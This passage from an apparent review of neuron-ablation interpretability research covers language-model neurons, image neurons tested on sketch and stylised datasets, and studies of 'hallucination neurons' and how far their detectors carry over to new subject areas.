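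About 200 neurons came close to both ideals on new sentences, counting a neuron separately at each position. Arora and his co-authors used mean ablation, which leaves steady signals in place, so neurons like number 692 can't explain the result. Earlier comparisons used the outputs that a layer adds to the running total, which made neurons look much less efficient. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the groups about 100 times smaller, roughly as small as groups of sparse autoencoder features.

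The team also studied 50 two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they identified 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

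A single neuron from the group for naming a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. As in the change from Scar to Simba, the model gives the intermediate answer instead of the final one. Unlike Yavuz's groups, the neuron works across many questions, which makes sense because all 50 ask for a state capital and can share the step from state to capital.

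Arora and colleagues also found twelve neurons with steady signals that were among the influential ones in every dataset they analysed. The team excluded these neurons by hand because they were always active and seemed to provide no information about a particular task. They probably appeared because of how the team selected neurons. For the capital questions, the team had no comparison prompt, so it scored each neuron by g × a, which is large for any steady signal that the answer depends on. With a comparison prompt, the score is g × (a − a′), which is close to zero for such a neuron. Yavuz used the first score for the capital questions and the second for patching.

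Other recent work suggests that only a minority of neurons matter much for any given token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Researchers may therefore have more neurons to search through in a larger model, even though it uses a smaller share of its neurons.

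Individual facts also seem to depend on many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This is compatible with Yavuz's finding that patching a few neurons can flip an answer, because patching, unlike removal, adds evidence for a particular wrong answer.

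## Image neurons on sketches and stylised pictures

Zhou's and Bau's teams ablated units only on photographs from the same collections as the training images. A unit that matters for photographs of bedrooms may not matter for drawings of them. Researchers can test this with versions of ImageNet that keep its 1,000 classes but change the pictures.

ImageNetV2 changes the images less than sketches or stylised pictures do. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the steps that had produced the original validation set, collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and paying workers to confirm the classes. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with AlexNet's dropping from 56.5% to 44.0%. The new photographs seem to be slightly harder to classify. When the team instead used the ten photographs per class that workers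 had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set.

The images in ImageNet-Sketch lack colour and much of the texture found in photographs. To build the set, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched the web for black-and-white sketches of each class and deleted unsuitable results by hand. Each class has 50 images, including flipped or rotated copies where the search found too few. AlexNet classifies only 12.0% of the images correctly.

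Stylized-ImageNet keeps the outlines of objects but replaces their texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet scored 92.9% on ordinary images and 16.4% on stylised ones. The same design reached 79.0% on stylised images when trained on them, so the outlines still contain enough information to identify most objects. Each stylised image also has an original photograph, which makes the set convenient for testing a neuron with and without the original texture.

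### Comparing activity across datasets

*Deephys* (Sarkar, Groth and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to follow individual neurons across these datasets with a visualisation tool. The team studied the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they divided its highest activation on the new dataset by its highest activation on the original one. Neuron 33 had a ratio of 110% on ImageNetV2, 87.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67% on Stylized-ImageNet. They took a lower ratio to mean that the new images contain less of what the neuron detects. Each ratio depends on just two images, so one unusual picture can change it a lot.

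A neuron can also stay active but respond to different classes. To measure this, the team averaged the neuron's activation over each class in both datasets and computed

spurious score = 1 − |ρ|

where ρ is the rank correlation between the two lists of averages. The score is close to 0 if the neuron ranks the classes in the same order. Because the formula ignores the sign of ρ, it is also 0 if the order is exactly reversed, which would be a drastic change. Neuron 177 shows the kind of change the team was looking for. The images that activated it most in ImageNetV2 came from much the same classes as in the original set. In Stylized-ImageNet only some did, and in ImageNet-Sketch most came from other classes.

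A high activation ratio does not show that a neuron still helps the network classify correctly. In an experiment with coloured digits, the team trained a small network on digits in which every class had its own colour, then swapped the colours between classes. A neuron that followed the shape of a digit kept 71.3% of its highest activation. Two neurons that followed colour kept more, 91% and 83.5%, but they now responded to the wrong digits and so were more likely to cause misclassifications.

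Sarkar and colleagues ablated no neurons, so all of this evidence is about activity. For instance, the ResNet-18 classified a sketch of a brain coral as wool, and the neurons most active on the sketch were ones that respond to wool in photographs. Those neurons probably helped cause the mistake, but confirming this would have required ablating them and checking whether the classification changed.

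### Why the drop can change when the neuron does not

In the second-to-last layer, researchers can calculate the effect of an ablation from recorded activations. The final layer is linear, which means that the score of each class is a constant plus the sum of every neuron's activation times a weight for that class. No later layer can compensate. If ablation changes a neuron's activation from a to a′, then

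fall in margin = (w_right − w_rival) × (a − a′)

Zeroing a neuron lowers the correct class's margin over a competing class by (w_right − w_rival) × the neuron's activation, where w_right and w_rival are its weights for the two classes. Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.1. If a photograph activates the neuron at 5, the margin falls by 0.4 × 5 = 2. If a sketch of the same object activates it at 2.5, the margin falls by 1. The network gets an image wrong after the ablation if the margin over any rival falls by more than its starting value.

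The drop in accuracy therefore depends on both the neuron and how many images have small margins. In this table, the margins of correctly classified images are spread evenly over the range shown, and the ablation corrects no mistakes.

| Images | Margin from the neuron | Range of margins | Accuracy before | Correct images lost | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2 | 0 to 10 | 90% | 20% | 18 points |
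| Sketches | 1 | 0 to 4 | 40% | 25% | 10 points |
| Sketches, neuron fully active | 2 | 0 to 4 | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| Harder sketches, neuron fully active | 2 | 0 to 4 | 12% | 50% | 6 points |

After the ablation, the network misclassifies the photographs that had margins below 2, which are a fifth of the 90% it had classified correctly. It also misclassifies the sketches that had margins below 1, which are a quarter of the 40% it had classified correctly.

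The neuron contributes half as much to the margin on sketches as on photographs, and the absolute drop in accuracy is a little more than half as large. But the relative drop is larger on sketches, so by that measure the network depends on the neuron more there. These results are compatible because the margin measures the neuron's contribution, the absolute drop measures how many more mistakes the network makes without it, and the relative drop measures what fraction of its accuracy on each kind of image the network loses.

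In the last two rows, the neuron's contribution is 2, the same as on photographs, but the absolute drop is 20 points in one and 6 in the other. Someone who saw only the fall from 18 points to 6 might conclude that the neuron had mostly stopped working on sketches.

If a study reports only accuracy, its results can be roughly corrected for differences in starting accuracy. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which accuracy depends, through a bell curve, on each image's difficulty and each classifier's skill. Suppose an ablation lowers skill by half a standard deviation on this curve everywhere. Accuracy then falls by about 12 points from 90%, 17 points from 40%, and 7 points from 12%. Converting accuracies to positions on the bell curve before subtracting them gives the same drop in all three cases. They offer the model as an illustration, not as an established explanation, so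 margins are the better measure when they are available.

Ablating neurons can also correct mistakes, and there are more to correct on out-of-distribution images. Removing the wool neurons might stop the network from mistaking brain coral for wool but also make it miss some real wool, and a small overall drop in accuracy could hide both changes.

### Strong and weak activations

Researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the few images that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much of a neuron's effect comes from such images. They zeroed every channel of a ResNet-50, one at a time, and ran the network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For each image, they measured the changes in accuracy and loss, ignoring whether the ablation helped or harmed, and averaged the two as fractions of their totals. They then sorted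 the images by how strongly each one activated the channel.

| Images included, strongest activation first | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has about 7.5 times the effect of the average image, but together these few images account for only 1.5% of the total. Most of the effect comes from weaker activations. This is consistent with the result for the bed unit, where about half of the correct classifications lost after its removal were outside the two classes that depended on it most.

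The result covers all classes together, so strong activations may still be important for a particular class. Small changes on thousands of images can add up to a large share of the total effect. Zero ablation also removes any steady signal from a channel, which spreads the effect across more images.

Weaker activations may matter more on sketches, where many neurons never reach the levels they reach on photographs. In the same ResNet-50, neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. If a drawing of a skier activated it only moderately, its output would resemble its output for a photograph of a dog. The name "skiing neuron", based on its strongest activations, would then poorly describe its effect on drawings.

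Descriptions can also be less reliable for unusual images. Ji and colleagues, who studied the cat's-eye neuron, tested their descriptions on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. In the same generated-picture test, an average of 75.5% of the pictures strongly activated the neuron, compared with 84.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on everyday scenes. The averages for two other description methods were about 14 and 9 points lower on the satellite model, at 43.2% and 37.4%.

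This comparison involves two separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that any neuron changed its role. The image generator may also have contributed to the result, because its pictures differed from real satellite images in viewpoint and texture. Even a correct description could have produced pictures that failed to activate the neuron.

### Ablation on shifted images

Hardly any published study ablates the same image neuron on ordinary photographs and on out-of-distribution images and compares the drops in performance. Perhaps the closest is *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), which used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network that answers "cat" is using shape, and one that answers "elephant" is using texture. Chen and colleagues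 zeroed channels one at a time and scored separately how much each mattered for shape-based and texture-based answers.

Some channels that appeared to detect textures were also very useful for recognising shapes. A label based on what activates a channel can therefore be too narrow, and removing a "texture" channel could hurt recognition even on images without the usual textures. However, both scores come from the same artificial pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how a channel's effect on photographs compares with its effect on sketches. The shape scores also depend on few images, because the standard ResNet-50 used shape for 22% of its correct answers, fewer than 200 pictures across 16 classes.

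The 2021 paper *Shape or Texture* varies the training images instead of the test images. It describes removing the neurons most specific to shape from two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one on Stylized-ImageNet. This damaged shape recognition more in the network trained on stylised pictures. Both networks were tested on ordinary photographs, so the result is evidence that training affects which neurons a network relies on, but not that a neuron's role carries over to new pictures.

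*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) discarded ResNet-50 neurons that responded mostly to backgrounds, then trained a new linear classifier on the rest. This improved accuracy on the group of images where the original classifier had been least accurate, apparently because the discarded neurons had contributed to its reliance on backgrounds. But retraining let the remaining neurons compensate for the missing ones, as in the experiment without the sentiment neuron, so the gain is not the effect of ablation alone.

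In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of removals on shifted images, but they removed directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. They mainly studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. They ranked the directions in the final layer by how strongly the classifier's weights use them, then removed the least used first. Removing 80% of them had little effect on ImageNet accuracy or on robustness across five shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Because the team removed many directions together and didn't score classes separately, the result can't show whether any one class depends on the same neuron in both photographs and shifted images.

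Their accuracy figures suggest which models to test. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 70% on the original images and averaged 30% on the five shifted sets. One of the larger CLIP models scored 75% and 72%, so ablating a neuron could lower its accuracy on shifted images much further. But CLIP's training images are far more varied and may well include drawings, so sketches might not be out-of-distribution for it in the stricter sense.

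### Choosing neurons that are more likely to transfer

A neuron's effect may fail to transfer because the search selected the neuron based on a coincidence in the photographs. For example, if several photographs of crocodiles also contain birds, a bird neuron can look important for recognising crocodiles. To avoid such neurons, *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) repeats the search on many random subsets of the images and keeps a neuron only if the search selects it in more than a chosen share τ of the repetitions.

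If each repetition leaves out any given image with probability p, they can guarantee with high confidence that the decision to include or exclude a neuron would stay the same after up to r changes to the image set, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5, so adding, deleting or replacing any five images would leave those decisions unchanged. Neurons that the search neither selects nor rejects often enough get no guarantee, and the method leaves them out.

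The team found groups of neurons for ImageNet classes and tested them on four shifted datasets, one of which adds noise and other distortions to photographs. The method improved accuracy on shifted data by up to 56% over the ordinary search, while using up to 41% fewer neurons. Its guarantee covers changes to only a few images in the search, and doesn't extend to a switch from photographs to drawings. The tests removed the neurons outside each group, so they measured whether the group was sufficient, not whether it was necessary.

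Removing the cat's-eye neuron mostly lowers accuracy on feline classes in photographs. Testing whether those classes also depend on it in sketches would be fairly simple. A researcher could ablate the neuron, measure accuracy and margins on the original photographs and on the 650 ImageNet-Sketch images of the 13 feline classes, and repeat both measurements with random neurons. If ablation randomly changed 2% of the sketches from correct to incorrect and another 2% from incorrect to correct, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy would be about 0.8 points. The sketches include flipped and rotated copies, so the true uncertainty would be somewhat larger. ImageNetV2 has only 130 feline photographs, so the same calculation gives 1.8 points.

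The choice of replacement value also affects the result. Suppose the neuron averages 1.0 over photographs and 0.4 over sketches, and a particular sketch of a cat activates it at 0.9. Replacing that value with the photograph average would raise the activation and could increase the network's confidence that the image shows a cat. Replacing it with the sketch average would lower the activation by 0.5, removing the signal that distinguishes the cat from other drawings.

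## Hallucination neurons tested in new subject areas

A language model hallucinates when it gives a plausible but false answer. The target class here is this behaviour, which can occur with any subject, from film trivia to medicine, so a new subject is a natural source of out-of-distribution data. If certain neurons cause hallucination, removing them should make the model give fewer false answers. A successful ablation would improve the model, unlike the removal of a bed unit.

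### The original claim

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it is hallucinating, and that scaling these neurons' activations changes its behaviour. They asked each of six models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Refusals such as "I don't know" didn't count as wrong answers. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer.

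For every neuron and token, they then calculated

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the list of its outgoing weights and y is the layer's total output. The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 20, its contribution is 0.05. This measures how much the neuron adds to the output, but not whether it pushes the model towards a true or a false answer.

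The team trained a linear classifier on the neurons' contributions, with an L1 penalty that reduced most of its weights to zero. They labeled only the answer tokens of false answers as hallucination. They used the answer tokens of true answers and all the surrounding words as counterexamples, so that the classifier wouldn't select neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. The hallucination neurons are the ones with positive weights, meaning that they contribute more when the answer is false. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 of them among its 348,160 neurons.

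The team tested the classifier on other questions using balanced sets of true and false answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares the classifier's average accuracy over the six models with that of classifiers that used the same number of random neurons.

| Test questions | Hallucination neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 78.8% | 62.4% |
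| Web questions (NQ-Open) | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Questions about invented things | 80.9% | 62.3% |

An example of the last type is a question about who makes a medicine that doesn't exist. The chosen neurons beat the random ones in every model and on every set, except for Llama-3.1-8B on these questions, where it scored only 43.1%.

To test the neurons' influence, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3, where 0 is zero ablation and 1 leaves the models unchanged. They then measured how readily the models went along with a user who was wrong. In one test, the question contained a false premise, such as cats having feathers. In another, the prompt supplied made-up facts. In a third, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Larger factors generally made the models more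 compliant, though the increase was not always steady.

The team interprets hallucination as a form of over-compliance, in which the model answers the user even though it doesn't have an answer. This is plausible, but the scaling tests didn't measure how often the model gives false answers to ordinary questions. The team also doesn't describe a control that scaled random neurons. To decide how many neurons to keep, the team maximised the classifier's accuracy plus the model's performance on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary questions, with the neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that can be suppressed with little harm to TriviaQA performance, so good performance there would not be independent evidence.

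A claim that hallucination neurons generalise to new questions can mean three things:

- **Detection transfers.** A classifier trained on one set of questions also predicts false answers on another.
- **Selection repeats.** A new search, run on the other questions, finds the same neurons.
- **The ablation effect transfers.** Removing the neurons changes the rate of false answers in the same way on both sets.

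Gao and colleagues showed that detection transfers to new subject areas, but didn't test whether a new search would select the same neurons or whether the effect of ablation transfers. Detection can transfer even if a new search selects different neurons, because both sets may carry the same information. It can also transfer when ablation has no effect in any subject area, since a neuron can predict false answers without causing them.

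### Detectors in six subject areas

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in six subject areas and tested each one in all six. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions per area. Like the original team, they trained linear classifiers on the neurons' contributions, with an L1 penalty.

They scored the detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen false answer than to a randomly chosen true one. Suppose a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two true answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector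 tends to rank true answers above false ones. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "true" and "false".

The average AUROC was 0.783 when training and test questions came from the same area and 0.563 when they came from different areas. The table shows the averages over the five models.

| Trained on | Form of the answer | General | Legal | Finance | Science | Moral | Code |
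|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free text | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal rulings | Five options | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial news | Three options | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| School science | Four options | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral judgments | Two options | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
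| Flaws in code | Two options | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The gap between same-area and cross-area scores appeared in all five models, so the failure to transfer is real. Its cause is less clear, because the areas differ in more than subject. The financial task, for instance, is to judge whether a news sentence is positive, negative or neutral. The study counts a wrong judgment as a hallucination, but misjudging a sentence has little in common with making up the author of a book.

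The best transfer was between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured reasoning. They are also the two areas in which the model picks from four or five options, so the detectors may have learned to detect uncertainty about which option to pick. Moral judgments and code also share a format and showed no such transfer, but the code detector barely works even on code, so it has little to transfer.

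Some detectors did much worse than guessing. In the model Nemotron-Mini-4B, the detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it rated the true answer as more likely to be a hallucination than the false one in 79% of pairs. The test had only 66 answers, but if half of them were false, scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The Vaddis suspect that some neurons have opposite roles in the two areas. A simpler possibility is that the detector learned to recognise one of the two answers, "yes" or "no". If most of the model's mistakes are "yes" on code and "no" on morals, a detector of "yes" would be systematically wrong on moral questions.

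Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, provide evidence that the kind of question affects how well detectors transfer, even within one subject. They trained detectors on four collections of medical questions, two from medical exams and two from PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research papers. In three of the four models they tested, detectors trained on one PubMedQA collection scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on the other. But in all four models, detectors trained on PubMedQA scored only 0.47 to 0.59 on the exam questions. So when a detector trained on trivia fails on legal questions, the form of the questions may matter as much as the change of subject.

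### No effect to transfer

Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the neurons' activations in three of their models, using 200 held-out questions per area. Zeroing the neurons raised the rate of false answers by 0.0019 in the area used to find them, or about seven more false answers in 3,600, and by 0.0001 in other areas. Tripling the activations lowered the rate by 0.0006 in the same area and by 0.0042 in others. None of these changes was statistically significant, and scaling random neurons had almost no effect.

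Zeroing the neurons had no effect in their original area, so the experiment could not test whether an effect transfers, and the 0.0001 is not evidence that it failed to. A failure to transfer would be, for example, a drop of 10 percentage points in the neurons' own area and no drop elsewhere. The Vaddis still recommend choosing neurons separately for each area before intervening, and warn that suppressing the wrong ones could increase hallucination. Their detection results make this a reasonable guess, but in their own interventions it made no difference which neurons they suppressed.

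The null result shows only that removing these neurons rarely changes whether an answer is right. The team doesn't report margins, so the neurons may still have made some answers more or less likely.

Vankadaru and colleagues found much the same when they raised or lowered neuron activations in models answering medical questions. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, steering the chosen neurons never had a statistically significant advantage over the controls. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage either.

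The reason may be that hundreds of other neurons carry the same information, so removing a few dozen leaves most of it in place, as with the neurons that mark machine-written text. In each model, a detector that used 500 random neurons from the best layer came within 0.007 of the best AUROC, which ranged from 0.767 to 0.863 across the models. Choosing the neurons carefully helped only when the detector used fewer than about 50.

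### Unstable selection among correlated neurons

It is also hard to decide which neurons to call hallucination neurons when many carry the same information. Unlike a squared penalty, an L1 penalty doesn't favour spreading weight across such neurons, so small accidents in the training data determine which ones the classifier keeps. Training the classifier on slightly different questions could replace one neuron with a near-copy, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

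Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B. They repeated the search on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, and found ten, eight and four neurons respectively. Nineteen of these 22 neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the search had not chosen. The unchosen neurons are potential substitutes, although a correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The team doesn't report how many randomly chosen neurons have correlations this strong, so they may be just as common among neurons in general.

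They also repeated the search on random resamples of the same data. They compared the resulting sets of neurons by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.47 on TriviaQA, 0.69 on BioASQ and 0.45 on NQ-Open. Two sets of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 would share about six. When the team used a squared penalty instead, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top neurons.

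This instability limits what the comparison between datasets can show. TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open had none. Four shared neurons are still far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of ten and eight would share 0.0002 on average. But the Jaccard similarities between datasets, from 0 to 0.29, were clearly lower than those between resamples of one dataset, so the choice of questions affects the result beyond the search's ordinary instability. Different neurons may matter for different questions, or the search may pick a different member of the same correlated group when the questions change. Checking whether the BioASQ neurons correlate closely with the TriviaQA ones would help distinguish these explanations.

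The detectors transferred much better than the lists of neurons. When a detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its AUROC ranged from 0.626 to 0.868 across all six pairings, where 0.5 is chance. The detector trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the searches on those two datasets had chosen no neurons in common.

The detector's accuracy on BioASQ, with true and false answers weighted equally, was only 54.0%. It usually ranked false answers above true ones, but the cut-off learned on NQ-Open separated them poorly. Using it on biomedical questions would require a new cut-off set from labelled biomedical examples.

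Researchers can also keep the chosen neurons and retrain the classifier's weights on new data. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) used prompts about simple facts to choose several thousand neurons in each of three models. They then trained new classifiers on those neurons for two other question sets. The best classifiers, applied before the model began its answer, reached an AUROC between 0.701 and 0.843.

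This success is weak evidence that the neurons are special, because on the original prompts, equally large random sets did slightly better than the chosen neurons in all three models. The choice mattered more in sets of 4 to 256 neurons, where the chosen ones beat the average random set from the same layers on TriviaQA in every model. On the other question set, the result varied by model. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did not remove any neurons, so their results are only about prediction.

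### What happened to accuracy

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons influence the answers, using 500 held-out questions and five random seeds. They tested the nine neurons from one TriviaQA search in Gemma 3 4B, and seven neurons from BioASQ in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Intervention | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
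|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| Chosen neurons set to zero | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

The team concludes that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons. In Gemma, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 12 of the 500 questions. Zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, or about seven questions, so the difference is about five questions. The reported p-value (below 0.001) comes from McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. The test was run between the ablated model and the intact one, so it is evidence that zeroing the chosen neurons has an effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of zeroing random neurons.

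In MedGemma, removing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while removing random ones raised it by 1.8. Removing a few random neurons can evidently move accuracy by a point or two in either direction, and the effects of removing the chosen neurons are not much larger.

The direction of the effect is a bigger problem, because zeroing and doubling these neurons each lowered accuracy in both models. If the neurons caused false answers, zeroing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it, and doubling them should do the opposite. The results look more like a slight general disturbance than the removal of a cause of hallucination. The team didn't check whether other abilities suffered, and names that check as the most important next step.

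Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because the team counted refusals as incorrect. Suppose the intact Gemma answered 49.6% of the questions correctly, refused 5.0% and gave false answers to 45.4%. If zeroing the neurons raised refusals to 15.0% and lowered accuracy to 47.2%, false answers would fall to 37.8%, so the model would hallucinate less despite being less accurate. It's impossible to tell from the published figures whether this happened, because they don't separate refusals from false answers.

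The choice of neurons could also explain the direction of the effect. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that contribute more to true answers. Removing the latter might well lower accuracy, and removing both kinds together could hide two opposite effects.

### Neurons for fake citations

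In one study, removing the chosen neurons reduced some false answers. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic papers on computer science topics, then checked each title, author list, year, venue and DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). They searched for neurons associated with errors in each of these five citation fields.

The team used an elastic net to reduce the problem of correlated neurons. It combines the L1 penalty with a small squared penalty, so similar neurons are more likely to stay in the classifier together. They repeated the search on 20 random half-samples of the data and kept only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. As in the original study, they used only neurons with positive weights. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of about 1.77 million. The table shows the accuracy in each field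 before and after the team zeroed that field's neurons.

| Field | Neurons | Intact model | Chosen neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy on titles and authors rose by about six points, the direction one would expect if the neurons promote errors. But the team asked for only about 100 references in each condition, so the gain is about six references, and the other three fields hardly improved or got worse. In the random control, removing a few hundred of the 1.77 million neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large drop. Until someone explains it, the large advantage over random neurons is hard to interpret.

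Removing one field's neurons also affected other fields. Removing the title neurons raised accuracy on years by 6.0 points, and removing the year neurons raised accuracy on authors by 5.7 points while slightly lowering it on years. Detectors hardly transferred between fields, with AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.59, so the effects of ablation can spread further than a detector's ability to predict errors. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on the same kinds of citations they had used to find the neurons, so the results don't show what would happen with, for example, medical papers.

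### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies tested different kinds of transfer, which accounts for some of the apparent conflict.

| Study | Detection on other questions | Same neurons in a new search | Ablation on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Mostly transfers | Not compared | Measured compliance, not false answers |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Mostly fails | Not compared across areas | No effect even in the original area |
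| Cavus and colleagues | Transfers, sometimes weakly | A few shared, none in all three sets | Not tested |

The studies probably disagree about detection mainly because they used different kinds of questions. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ all require short factual answers in the model's own words, and two teams found that detectors transferred among them. The Vaddis tested transfer from trivia to classification tasks with fixed options. The choice of models explains less of the disagreement. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B appear in both the original study and the Vaddis', and detectors trained on general knowledge in those two models averaged about 0.64 in the other five areas. That is higher than the average of 0.59 for all five models, but still far below the scores within an area.

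The studies also labelled answers differently. The original team and Cavus's team kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts or incorrectly in all ten, which removes lucky guesses and occasional mistakes from the training data. The Vaddis labelled a single answer to each question. Cavus's team also counted refusals as hallucinations, so its detectors may partly respond to signs that a model is about to refuse.

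The teams also scaled the contributions differently. The Vaddis multiplied each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing weights but didn't divide by the layer's total output. If legal texts produce larger activations throughout a layer than trivia questions do, a neuron's score rises even if its share of the output stays the same. A classifier with fixed weights could then wrongly predict hallucination. Vankadaru and colleagues found that detectors did almost equally well with raw activations and with normalised contributions, but that comparison doesn't show whether normalisation helps a detector transfer to a new subject.

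The original study's results on the neurons' influence are compatible with the Vaddis' results. A neuron could make a model more likely to accept a false premise without affecting whether it correctly names a novel's author, a possibility Vaddi and Vaddi raise themselves. Most of their tasks also require the model to pick from fixed options, which leaves little room for it to decline to answer. If the neurons mainly affect whether a model answers or declines, such tasks are poorly suited to detecting the effect.

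## Removing a misleading gender cue from a job classifier

If a neuron causes hallucination in general, removing it should have the same effect in every subject area. But the effect should reverse on new data if the neuron carries a misleading cue that a classifier relies on. Such a cue, also called a spurious correlation, is a signal that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else.

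Suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. In its training data, 95% of the professors are men and 95% of the nurses are women. One unit is active on words such as "she" and pushes the answer towards "nurse". This raises the margin for a female nurse and lowers it for a female professor. In a new set of biographies, each job has as many women as men. The counts in this table are invented.

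| Biographies | Familiar set | Correct, intact | Correct, unit removed | New set | Correct, intact | Correct, unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual gender for the job | 950 | 931 | 855 | 500 | 490 | 450 |
| Other gender | 50 | 20 | 40 | 500 | 200 | 400 |
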